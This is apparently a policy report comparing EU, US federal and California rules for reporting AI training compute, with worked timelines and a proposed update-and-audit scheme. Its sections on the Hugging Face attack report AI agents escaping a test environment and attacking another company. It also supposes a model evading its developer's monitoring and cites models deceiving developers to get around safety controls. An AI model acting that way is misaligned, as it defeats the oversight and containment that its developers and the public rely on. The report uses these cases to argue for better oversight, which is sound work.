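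A provider can use its notification to argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission wants such arguments to include the model's test scores, or forecasts of them if the model doesn't exist yet. It also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It does not accept safeguards as an argument, because needing them implies that the model poses a risk. The provider must justify the exception, and its other duties continue while the Commission decides.

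If the Commission exempts a model, the provider must notify the Commission again when the facts behind the decision change substantially. A developer that won an exemption with a planned total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and then doubled that total would probably have to notify again. This is the clearest duty to update in the EU's system, but it applies only to exempted models.

Companies can also sign a code of practice, which gives them a way to demonstrate compliance and includes its own reporting commitments. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and reports that X signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta did not sign. Companies have the same two weeks to submit the compute notification whether or not they sign, because the notification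 is a duty under Article 52, while the code is a way to meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55, on matters such as documentation, copyright and risk management.

A company that trains a model only for its own staff probably does not have to notify the Commission unless it later decides to place the model on the market, although the rules are less clear for this case. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The Commission still expects notifications during training, but it describes the companies that should send them as providers that train a model "with a view to placing" it on the market.

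### The American federal proposal

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing, or intending to develop, very capable AI models. The companies had to report any "ongoing or planned" training, along with the protections around it, who held the model weights and the results of safety tests. The department began by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as likely developers.

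A draft rule for a permanent reporting system, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, would have required American companies and anyone else in the United States to report any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. Reports would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. The April report, for example, would have covered runs planned for the period up to 15 October.

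These first reports would have been short, and the department would have replied with questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

Quarterly reporting dates with a six-month outlook were well suited to planned compute. If a developer decided on a run at least three months before starting it, a reporting date would always fall in between, so the department would learn of the run before it began. With less notice, the report could come after training had started. For example, a developer that decided on 16 April to start a run on 1 May would have reported it on 15 July, 75 days into training. The quarterly dates also provided for regular updates, which the EU's system mostly lacks.

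However, the draft did not explicitly require a FLOP total. A company would have had to identify the runs it expected to exceed 10^26 operations, but not say by how much. The department could have asked for the total in its questions, since its list of topics was open-ended.

The draft was also vague about what counted as one run. It defined training broadly enough to include reinforcement learning, but did not specify whether a developer should add the stages together. In the earlier example, pre-training takes 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP and reinforcement learning another 2.3 × 10^25. If the stages counted separately, neither would exceed 10^26 and the developer would have nothing to report.

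The draft was clearer about how to count operations. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as in 6 × P × D. It included integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer could not lower its total by changing the number format.

The department thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, which included a separate one for large computing clusters. It estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting. For 15 companies, that would be about 330 hours each, which is very little for a company that can afford a training run large enough to report.

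President Donald Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The draft rule relied on both the order and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports but did not change that law, so another administration could try to require them again. No federal duty to report planned training compute seems to have replaced the one in the order.

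### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers "frontier developers", defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model and has used, "or intends to use", more than 10^26 operations for it. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to the model.

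Becoming a frontier developer does not in itself trigger a report in California, which has no equivalent of the EU notification. A company does not have to tell the state that it has started a run or expects to exceed 10^26 operations. It has to work out for itself whether the law covers it, and no official sees the calculation.

The main public document is a transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new frontier model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, except for access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company can therefore use a model internally for months without publishing a report.

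The report must give the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them, and the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. It does not have to include training compute. A developer whose group of companies had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year counts as a "large frontier developer" and must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved, but it does not have to give a FLOP figure either.

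A developer must publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version, but the law doesn't define that term in FLOP or any other unit. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk and how they decide when a change is substantial. Two companies that add the same amount of reinforcement learning could therefore reasonably disagree about whether a new report is required.

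Two other duties can bring information to the state before release. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

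Both duties concern frontier models, which the law defines in the past tense: a frontier model "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. On a literal reading, a model that has used 9 × 10^25 FLOP is not yet a frontier model, even if its developer plans to exceed the threshold and is already a frontier developer. The legislature may not have intended this distinction, but it would affect whether a developer has to report an incident during training.

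The legislature seems to have recognized that coverage could be hard to predict. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them.

### New York and Illinois

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) points out that California's law inspired New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and that both have the same threshold as California's. They are therefore likely to rely mainly on safety documents and incident reports rather than advance notice of training compute. But their deadlines and the recipients of reports may differ, and New York amended its act after passing it. A developer should check each state's current text rather than assume that a report to California also satisfies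 the other two.

The rules whose details are settled above compare as follows. The federal row shows the 2024 draft, which never took effect.

| Report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Compute that counts | Updates | FLOP figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | The model passes 10^25 FLOP, or the provider learns that it will | Two weeks | European Commission | Planned or completed | Only for exempted models | Yes |
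| US federal draft | A run above 10^26, under way or planned within six months | Four fixed dates a year | Commerce Department | Planned or completed | Every quarter | Only if the department asked |
| California transparency report | Deployment of a model above 10^26 | On or before deployment | The public | Completed | For substantially modified versions | No |
| California internal-use summary | A large developer assesses the risks of using such a model internally | Every three months, or on its own schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Completed | As appropriate | No |
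| California incident report | A critical safety incident with such a model | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Completed | Optional | No |

### One run on the calendar

The worked example shows how far apart these dates can be. The developer plans 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and leaves reinforcement learning out of the plan. Pre-training starts on 1 March (day 0) and ends on day 92. The developer then decides to do 60 days of reinforcement learning. Total compute passes 10^26 FLOP on about day 117 and reaches 1.13 × 10^26 by the end. Staff start using the model when training ends, and the developer releases it to the public on day 200.

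Suppose also that the developer makes its estimate two weeks before training starts, has more than $500 million in revenue and has never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. For the federal column, suppose that the 2024 draft had become law and that the stages of training counted as one run.

| Day | Date | What happens | European Commission | Commerce Department, under the draft | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
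| −14 | 15 February | The developer estimates 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP | The two weeks start | – | – |
| 0 | 1 March | Pre-training starts | **Notification due: 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP** | – | – |
| 10 | 11 March | The model passes 10^25 FLOP | Systemic-risk duties begin | – | – |
| 45 | 15 April | Pre-training continues | – | Nothing to report | – |
| 92 | 1 June | Pre-training ends and the developer commits to reinforcement learning | – | – | The company becomes a frontier developer |
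| 117 | 26 June | The model passes 10^26 FLOP | – | – | The model becomes a frontier model |
| 136 | 15 July | Reinforcement learning continues | – | **First report due** | – |
| 152 | 31 July | Training ends and staff start to use the model | – | – | Internal-use summaries may follow |
| 200 | 17 September | Release | Documentation available on request | – | **Transparency report due, without a FLOP figure** |

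The Commission learns of the model 200 days before its release. The timing depends little on the quality of the estimate, because the planned compute is so far above 10^25 FLOP. Even if the developer made no estimate and waited until the model passed the threshold, the notification would be due on day 24.

The figure the Commission receives is too low, though, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. After day 92, the developer knows its notification is wrong, but Article 52 does not clearly require a correction. A careful developer would send one anyway. Otherwise, the Commission may not see the right number until it asks for the documentation, possibly after release.

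Leaving out reinforcement learning has a much larger effect on the federal date. If the original plan had included it, the total would have been 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. If the developer already had that plan in mid-January, it would have reported the run on 15 January, 45 days before the start. Instead, the Commerce Department first hears of the run six months after that, on day 136, which is 19 days after the model has passed the threshold. Even if the department sent its questions the same day, the answers might not arrive until day 166, two weeks after training has ended.

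In California, the first sign of the model may be the developer's safety framework. The company becomes a large frontier developer on day 92 and has to publish one, but the framework covers its general approach and does not have to mention this model. The Office of Emergency Services might learn of the model from an internal-use summary. But a company that files its first summary three months after its staff start using the model would do so around day 243, six weeks after the release. The transparency report on day 200 is the first document about this model that the law is certain to require.

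A serious incident would change that order. If the model evaded the developer's monitoring on day 130 in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, the developer would have to report it within 15 days of finding out. If the same thing happened on day 100, when training compute would total only 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the law would, on the literal reading, encourage a report but not require one.

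New York and Illinois would probably also learn of the model around its release, or earlier if there was an incident, to the extent that their laws work like California's.

Dividing every compute figure in the example by ten shows how the EU's rules apply to a run planned to stay below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The plan is then 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the final total is 1.13 × 10^25. The developer does not have to notify the Commission at the start. On day 92, it commits to reinforcement learning and can calculate that the model will pass the threshold, so the notification is due by day 106, eleven days before the model passes it. If nobody updates the forecast and the developer notices only when the model passes the threshold, the notification is due by day 131, three weeks before training ends and well before the release.

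### What is known of compliance

The EU's duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025. If a company was already training, or planning to train, a model above the threshold for later release in the EU, the Commission expected it to send a notification within two weeks, by 16 August 2025. Companies that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into line with the Act.

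For the first year, the European Commission could not fine anyone. It announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that its AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Fines can now reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can fine the company and, on its own initiative, designate the model as posing systemic risk. But it first has to find out about the model, which is much easier after release than during training.

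The AI Office used its investigative powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen has reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models.

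The AI Office probably sent the requests on Monday 24 August 2026. Mätzler gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and he is likely to know because his firm represents providers before the AI Office. Mondaq gives 29 August, which was a Saturday. Mätzler says providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55, such as evaluating the model and reducing its risks.

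Neither account mentions questions about missing or inaccurate compute notifications. Companies may have complied, or the AI Office may have started with omissions that anyone can see. Outsiders can tell when a summary of training data is missing, but not when a notification is. The AI Office also prefers informal cooperation during training, so it may have settled some cases without a formal request.

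No company seems to have published its notification, and it is unclear how many the Commission has received. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but it is unclear whether the Commission has published one yet. Readers could use such a list to check whether a well-known model is missing, but not whether the developer notified on time or gave an accurate figure. The list would not have to include compute totals.

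Even less is known about California. Internal-use summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, using only anonymous, combined information. It doesn't have to report how many developers the law covers or how close their models are to the threshold.

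Outsiders can check whether a developer published a transparency report, but they often can't tell whether it had to. For example, if Sam McCandlish's statement about the 2026 Claude models is true, California's law did not require a transparency report for most of them. Anthropic may publish the same information anyway, and California accepts a system card, the document that many developers release with a new model, in place of a separate report. Readers therefore can't infer from a system card that the model is above the threshold, or from the lack of one that the developer broke the law.

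The federal government's one round of compulsory reporting is equally hard to judge. The Commerce Department treated the answers to its 2024 survey as confidential business information. In the draft rule, it gave only an estimate of zero to 15 companies. That range is too wide to show how many companies reported a planned run, and it doesn't show whether those runs turned out as planned.

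## Whether reports tied to a compute threshold can come in time

A compute report should help an authority prepare for decisions about when a developer starts training a model, how it tests the model, when staff begin to use it and when the public gets access. It helps to judge a rule that requires such reports by whether the report arrives before the decision it should inform, whether the compute threshold catches the models that matter, and whether the developer must correct the figure when its plans change.

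No existing rule does well on all three. The EU gets early notice of very large runs but doesn't clearly require corrections, and California may receive no report on a particular model before deployment.

### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing of two models, one of which OpenAI had not released, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If the report on that model had been due at release, it would have come after the attack, or not at all if OpenAI never released the model.

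The European Commission might have known about both models before the attack, if each took more than 10^25 FLOP to train and OpenAI planned to offer it in the EU. But officials would have learned from a compute figure only that two large models existed, not that the agents could escape the test environment. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in a lawsuit he filed in November 2026 that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its testing properly. An early notification would have helped only if it had led an official to ask OpenAI about its security and monitoring.

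Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's SB 53 did not cover the attack. The main reason seems to have been the law's definition of an incident, not its compute threshold. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that companies only have to report incidents that involve deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". The National Law Review also lists unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a model that deceives its own developer to get around safety controls. A break-in at another company that injures nobody may fit none of these descriptions, and lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would not have changed that.

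The EU's rules did better in this case. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the attack reportable under the AI Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

### Objections to compute as a trigger

Heim and Koessler's practical argument for compute is that developers must plan for it in advance, which applies however they train their models. Epoch AI makes a similar argument in a 2025 essay written with contributors to a Google DeepMind newsletter, and adds that others can audit the compute figure afterwards and compare it across companies. But most of the essay explains why compute has become a worse guide to capability. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute, and larger runs consistently produced stronger models. The essay describes three problems with relying on compute today.

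A little reasoning training can improve a model a lot. The essay compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI probably made by training GPT-4o further. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, although the extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. At the same ratio, a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training would finish at no more than 5.5 × 10^25, so it would be below a 10^26 threshold both before and after the improvement.

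Part of that gain came from letting o1-high use more compute to answer each question, so the comparison overstates the effect of training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a better example because the scores come from the same model at different points in training. During reinforcement learning, its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71%. The reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

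The essay replies that a threshold only needs to identify models that deserve scrutiny, not predict how capable each one is. This justifies a low threshold better than it justifies 10^26, because a leading model will probably pass a low threshold during pre-training, before reasoning training makes it much stronger. Lawmakers could instead give each operation of reasoning training more weight, but nobody knows what the right weight is, and it would probably change with the next training method.

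Another problem is that simply adding pre-training and post-training compute leaves some compute out. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of that model's pre-training compute, though the essay calls this an extreme case. Developers also use models to build practice environments for other models, with tasks, tools and scoring rules, as the makers of Kimi K2 did.

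Better counting rules can solve part of this. For example, President Biden's executive order left out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts if the data is private. But even a rule that added the training of parent models and reward models would not show how much each contributed to the final model.

The last problem is that good tools let a model do more. Anthropic's Claude Code gives a Claude model access to external tools and databases, which makes it much better at programming without any further training. A compute figure from before a training run cannot account for tools that someone builds a year later. In such cases, an authority can use compute only to decide where to start looking, and it needs later tests to find out what the complete system can do.

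More efficient pre-training algorithms are easier to deal with. If they were the only change, the essay argues, lawmakers could adjust the threshold from time to time. For example, if a new method halved the compute needed for a given level of performance, a threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would catch the same level of performance as 10^26 did before. But lawmakers would still need to find out that the method exists, and developers have good reason to keep it secret.

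### How many models would pass each threshold

Forecasts of how many models will pass a threshold, by contrast, seem to support raising it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that the number of models above 10^25 FLOP will rise from about 30 in April 2025 to 165 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI suggests that regulators will have to either cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time.

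| Forecast | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Kumar and Manning's low and high figures mark a 90% range, while Epoch AI's come from a conservative and an aggressive scenario. In the conservative scenario, investment in the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, and only about three models a year use close to as much compute as the largest run. In the aggressive scenario, the largest cluster costs about $1 trillion by 2030.

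Kumar and Manning start from the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute accounted for about 90% of training compute.

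An authority may receive more or fewer reports than these counts. Some models will be available only in countries such as China, where neither EU nor American rules apply, which makes the counts too high. They may also be too low, because they leave out companies that modify someone else's model and because both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database, which includes only notable models.

Even so, the workload looks manageable. An increase from 30 to 165 models in less than four years averages fewer than 40 new models a year, though more of them would come towards the end. An authority could easily read 40 short notifications, but examining 40 models properly would take far more staff. It therefore makes sense to set a low threshold for notification and stricter criteria for the more demanding duties.

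Both forecasts become less useful if leading models stay below 10^26 FLOP, as Sam McCandlish's statement about Anthropic's 2026 models suggests some do. Kumar and Manning fitted their model to data that ends in 2023, before reasoning training became important. The 40% of compute they assign to released models also looks high, because Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute. If released models got a quarter of the compute forecast for them, new models would reach the forecast counts about a year later than predicted, since compute grows roughly fourfold a year.

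The total could still be about right if other companies train enough very large models. But the count doesn't show whether a threshold catches the most capable models. If 30 models were above 10^26 and the strongest were at 8 × 10^25, a 10^26 threshold would produce many reports but miss the strongest model. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, even though the growing number of models above it is a reason to raise it. For a simple notification, missing a leading model is a worse mistake than collecting too many reports, so the threshold should stay low.

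Kumar and Manning also examine a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. In their median forecast, it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But a developer can't tell whether it is above the threshold unless it knows how large its rivals' runs are, so the authority would have to publish a fixed number, perhaps once a year. One very large run could also raise the threshold too far. If someone had trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26 FLOP and miss a larger number of efficient models than California's does now.

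### California's review of November 2026

Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws on 18 September 2026. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that he asked for recommendations on expanding the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack". The state's Government Operations Agency published the result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The agency worked with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Its recommendations are not binding, and most would need new legislation.

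The published summaries focus on standards, auditors and shutdowns. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the recommendations in detail, and none of those listed would change the 10^26 FLOP threshold. One would have developers report how much computing they use to automate AI development.

The summaries also differ on whom the new standards would cover. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes baseline standards for all AI companies, while UA.News writes that they would apply to major developers of advanced models. If the standards applied to all AI companies, even a two-person start-up would have to arrange independent safety tests. The legislature would probably have to exempt some companies, and Ziosi lists which companies to cover among the design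 choices California faces in carrying out SB 53.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report advising the state, proposed thresholds that consider a model's capabilities, number of commercial users and level of risk as well as compute, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. California then chose compute and revenue, which are easier to apply. The report's other measures would have been of little help in advance, because a start-up has no users or test scores before its first model exists.

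The proposed changes to incident reporting would give developers 48 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days. In the previous section's example, the developer discovers an incident on day 130. It would have to report the incident by day 132, with almost three weeks of training left, instead of by day 145. Combined with a wider definition of a critical incident, the shorter deadline would probably do more about attacks like the one on Hugging Face than any compute figure could.

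The agency also wants state officials to be able to order a shutdown when a model threatens imminent catastrophe or a serious loss of human control. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could challenge it in court. But officials can't shut down a model they don't know about, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to tell the state when they are training one. The proposed independent testing at every stage of training could fill this gap if the law made developers arrange it before a run begins. Requiring developers to notify the state in advance would also fill it, and could become law much sooner than a system of licensed auditors.

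Legislators could introduce bills starting on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, which suggests a new compute threshold is not the first priority.

### What other triggers would gain and cost

Each of these alternatives would fix some of the weaknesses of a 10^26 threshold:

| Remedy | What it gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
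| A threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers | Earlier coverage of efficient models | More models, and distilled ones can still escape |
| Revenue or research spending | Developers know before a run whether the law covers them | No information about a particular model |
| Capability tests | Direct evidence of what a model can do | Results arrive only after much of the training |
| Disclosure of AI's role in AI research | Shows work that no model's total includes | Hard to define and measure |
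| A waiting period before internal use | Gives an authority time to act | Delays useful work and needs a clear starting point |

California could adopt the first remedy by changing one number and keeping its revenue condition. In the worked example, the company would become a frontier developer on the first day of pre-training instead of day 92. The model would pass the threshold on day 10 instead of day 117, so incident-reporting duties would begin 107 days earlier. Kumar and Manning's middle forecast has about twice as many models above 10^25 as above 10^26, but the revenue condition would spare small companies.

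The strongest criticism of this remedy is that it still relies on a model's own compute. A student model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would not be covered even if its parent had used 10^26 FLOP. A revenue condition also excludes a company that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has nothing to sell yet. The term "large developer" could instead cover any developer with either high revenue or high research spending.

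A threshold based on research spending has the advantage that companies know last year's figure before a run starts. Which companies it covers depends heavily on where it is set. By Denain and Wu's figures, a threshold of $1 billion of research compute a year would have covered OpenAI but not MiniMax or Z.ai, while one of $100 million would have covered all three.

A proposed California ballot measure would also regulate at the company level. It would create a commission to regulate companies that do substantial AI research and development in the state and meet certain thresholds of scale (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). Such a rule covers internal models, distilled models and research agents without anyone having to divide FLOP among them. But an authority would still need a separate report for each large run to know what a company is training and when it will finish.

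Capability tests measure what authorities want to know more directly than compute does, but they are hard to time. R1-Zero's base model scored 10% on a mathematics competition and 71% after reinforcement learning, so a test of the base model alone would have missed the improvement. Testing would have to continue through post-training, at intervals that depend on how quickly the model improves. Testers also need to be independent of developers. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told the California Senate that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reports. California's agency therefore suggests that the state could assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers would not choose their own.

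Disclosing the compute used to automate AI research would cover activity that training-compute reports can miss. If a company ran research agents on 10,000 chips for 91 days, it would use 21.8 million chip-hours, more than a third of what the 80-day pre-training run in the worked example would use. Under the EU's rules, most of this compute would not count towards any model, because it would produce better methods rather than training data or weights. An authority that saw this number double every quarter would have a warning that research might be speeding up.

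The same agents may improve training code and fix billing software on the same day. A rule would have to specify how to divide their time, and companies would probably divide it in different ways. Chip-hours are a better unit than FLOP because companies already record them and agents spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish. But even an accurate count of chip-hours would not show whether the agents had achieved anything.

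A waiting period before internal use would be the most direct way to make sure a report comes in time. With a 30-day wait, staff in the worked example could start using the model on day 182 instead of day 152. The authority would have a month to read the developer's risk assessment and ask questions. The developer could meanwhile use its chips for other work, but it would lose a month of help from its best model, and competitors in countries without such a rule would not.

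A waiting period that exempted all tests would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. But banning tests during the wait would be unwise, because developers need them to find out what is dangerous. A more practical rule would allow tests only in an environment that an independent evaluator had checked. The wait should also apply to any intermediate version that staff want to use, since a developer could otherwise start using a model while its training officially continued.

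Developers could avoid much of the delay by giving notice before training ends. In the example, a developer that gave 30 days' notice on day 122 could let staff use the model on day 152 as planned. But the authority would have less information, because the model would still be changing, and the developer would have to restart the wait if a late test revealed a serious new risk.

### A reporting schedule with corrections

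A modest reporting rule could combine the EU's early notification with the updates from the American draft. It would apply to any run for which the developer expects a total of more than 10^25 FLOP, including post-training and private synthetic data. The developer would have four duties:

- Report the planned total 30 days before pre-training, divided by stage, with the expected dates and the method of calculation.
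- Send an update within seven days if the forecast differs by at least 10% from the last reported figure, rises above another legal threshold, or involves a delay of more than two weeks.
- Report the completed total before staff start to use the model.
- Explain the difference between the planned and completed totals within 30 days of the end of training.

In another example, the developer uses the same cluster but plans for reinforcement learning from the start. It expects 80 days of pre-training, followed by 60 days of reinforcement learning that use a quarter as much compute. On day 130, it decides to extend reinforcement learning by 30 days because the model is still improving.

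| Day | What the developer learns or decides | Expected total (10^25 FLOP) | Difference from last report | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | Plan for all stages | 10.4 | – | Planned figure |
| 20 | Utilisation is 38% instead of 40% | 9.8 | −5% | Nothing |
| 75 | Pre-training will last 12 days longer | 11.3 | +9% | Nothing |
| 130 | Reinforcement learning will last 30 days longer | 12.5 | +20% | Update by day 137 |
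| 182 | Training ends | 12.5 | 0% | Completed figure before staff use the model |
| 212 | – | 12.5 | 0% | Explanation due by this day |

The forecast briefly falls below 10^26 FLOP on day 20. This should not release the developer from any duties, because a small change in utilisation could otherwise move it in and out of the rules. The rules should stop applying to the developer only if the completed training compute is below the threshold.

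The rule compares each forecast with the last figure the developer reported, not with its last internal forecast. Otherwise a developer could raise its forecast by 9% four times, ending 41% above the reported figure, without sending an update.

A 10% limit is a compromise. With a 5% limit, the developer in this example would send three updates, for the changes on days 20, 75 and 130. With a 30% limit, the margin the Commission allows for estimates, it would send none for changes in compute alone. A limit tighter than the Commission's margin is reasonable because the developer compares two of its own figures, calculated the same way, so many errors in the method affect both equally. If it changes the method, it should recalculate the old figure before comparing.

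The limit would also have caught the mistake in the original example, where the developer left reinforcement learning out of its plan. On day 92 the forecast would have risen from the reported 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP to 1.13 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer would have had to send an update by day 99, 18 days before the model passed the American threshold.

The condition about delays covers schedule changes that don't affect total planned compute. When Anthropic moved a pre-training run from November to January, its planned compute may not have changed, but an authority that had reserved staff for the original dates would have needed to know about the delay.

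The explanation at the end can be very short:

| Stage | Planned (10^25 FLOP) | Completed (10^25 FLOP) | Difference | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.3 | 9.1 | +0.8 | 12 more days, partly offset by lower utilisation |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.1 | 3.4 | +1.3 | 30 more days, and a larger budget after the longer pre-training |
| **Total** | **10.4** | **12.5** | **+2.1** | |

After a few runs, the authority would know how far this developer's plans usually differ from the results. If the totals always ended 30% above the plans, officials could assume that a run planned at 8 × 10^25 FLOP would likely reach 10^26. They could also ask the developer why its forecasts had not improved.

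Developers would need a reason to report on time. SB 53 caps the penalty for a large developer at $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. That is less than 1% of the roughly $140 million that 10^26 FLOP might cost in chip time. A penalty linked to turnover, like the EU's, would give a large company a stronger reason to keep its forecast up to date.

### What to publish and what to keep confidential

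The planned figure and its updates should be confidential, for commercial reasons and because a thief could use the expected dates to work out when valuable weights will exist. The number of chips, the location of the cluster, the size of the model and the amount of data are even more sensitive. An authority that collects these details for every large run becomes a target itself, so it should ask for them only when it needs them to check a figure.

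Developers should give regulators unredacted compute reports, even when the reports contain confidential information. California's agency proposes a similar rule for independent auditors, who would give state regulators their findings without redactions. Regulators can only judge an explanation if they see which stage of training changed and why.

When the developer releases the model, the completed total should become public to two significant figures, along with the counting rule. For the run above, the public would see 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP but not how it was divided between pre-training and reinforcement learning. A developer with a strong commercial reason could delay publication by up to a year. If a developer never releases the model, the total could stay confidential, but the authority should still include the run in its statistics.

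Those statistics could include the number of reported runs each year, the number of late reports, and the typical difference between planned and completed compute. With only a handful of developers, however, readers might work out which company a number describes. To prevent this, the authority could combine several years of data or publish ranges, such as "between five and ten runs finished more than 20% above plan".

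## Auditing a figure from the developer's own records

An authority that receives a completed total can't tell from the number alone whether it is right. An auditor with access to the company can check the total against the records that engineers, data teams and accountants keep of a large training run. Each group keeps its records for its own purposes, so a mistake in one set usually shows up as a mismatch with another.

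### The records and how they fit together

| Record | What the auditor learns from it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster job log | Which chips worked on which job, and when | Invoices and checkpoint dates |
| Training configuration | The model's design, numerical precision and batch size (the tokens processed per step) | The saved model |
| Token count | How much data the model processed | Number of steps × batch size |
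| Checkpoints | Copies of the model saved during training, with dates and step numbers | Token count and job log |
| Invoices | How many chip-hours the developer paid for | The sum of all jobs in the log |

Some of these comparisons are simple. A model with 700 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1.4 terabytes, so a checkpoint half that size would cast doubt on the parameter count. If the batch size in the configuration is 30 million tokens and the last checkpoint comes from step 690,000, the model has processed 20.7 trillion tokens.

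Invoices are most useful when the developer rents its chips, because another company issues the invoices. A developer that owns its chips has purchase records instead, which show how many chips it bought but not how it used them.

The auditor doesn't need to examine every job equally closely. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors under such a slowdown start with the jobs that use the most compute and check what they are for. The same approach suits a training total. In the worked example, pre-training and reinforcement learning together take about 109 million chip-hours, while an experiment on 100 chips takes 2,400 chip-hours a day.

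### Chip-hours against tokens

In the worked example, the developer reports 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP of completed pre-training, based on 30,000 chips running for 92 days at an average utilisation of 38%. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. The model is dense and has 700 billion parameters.

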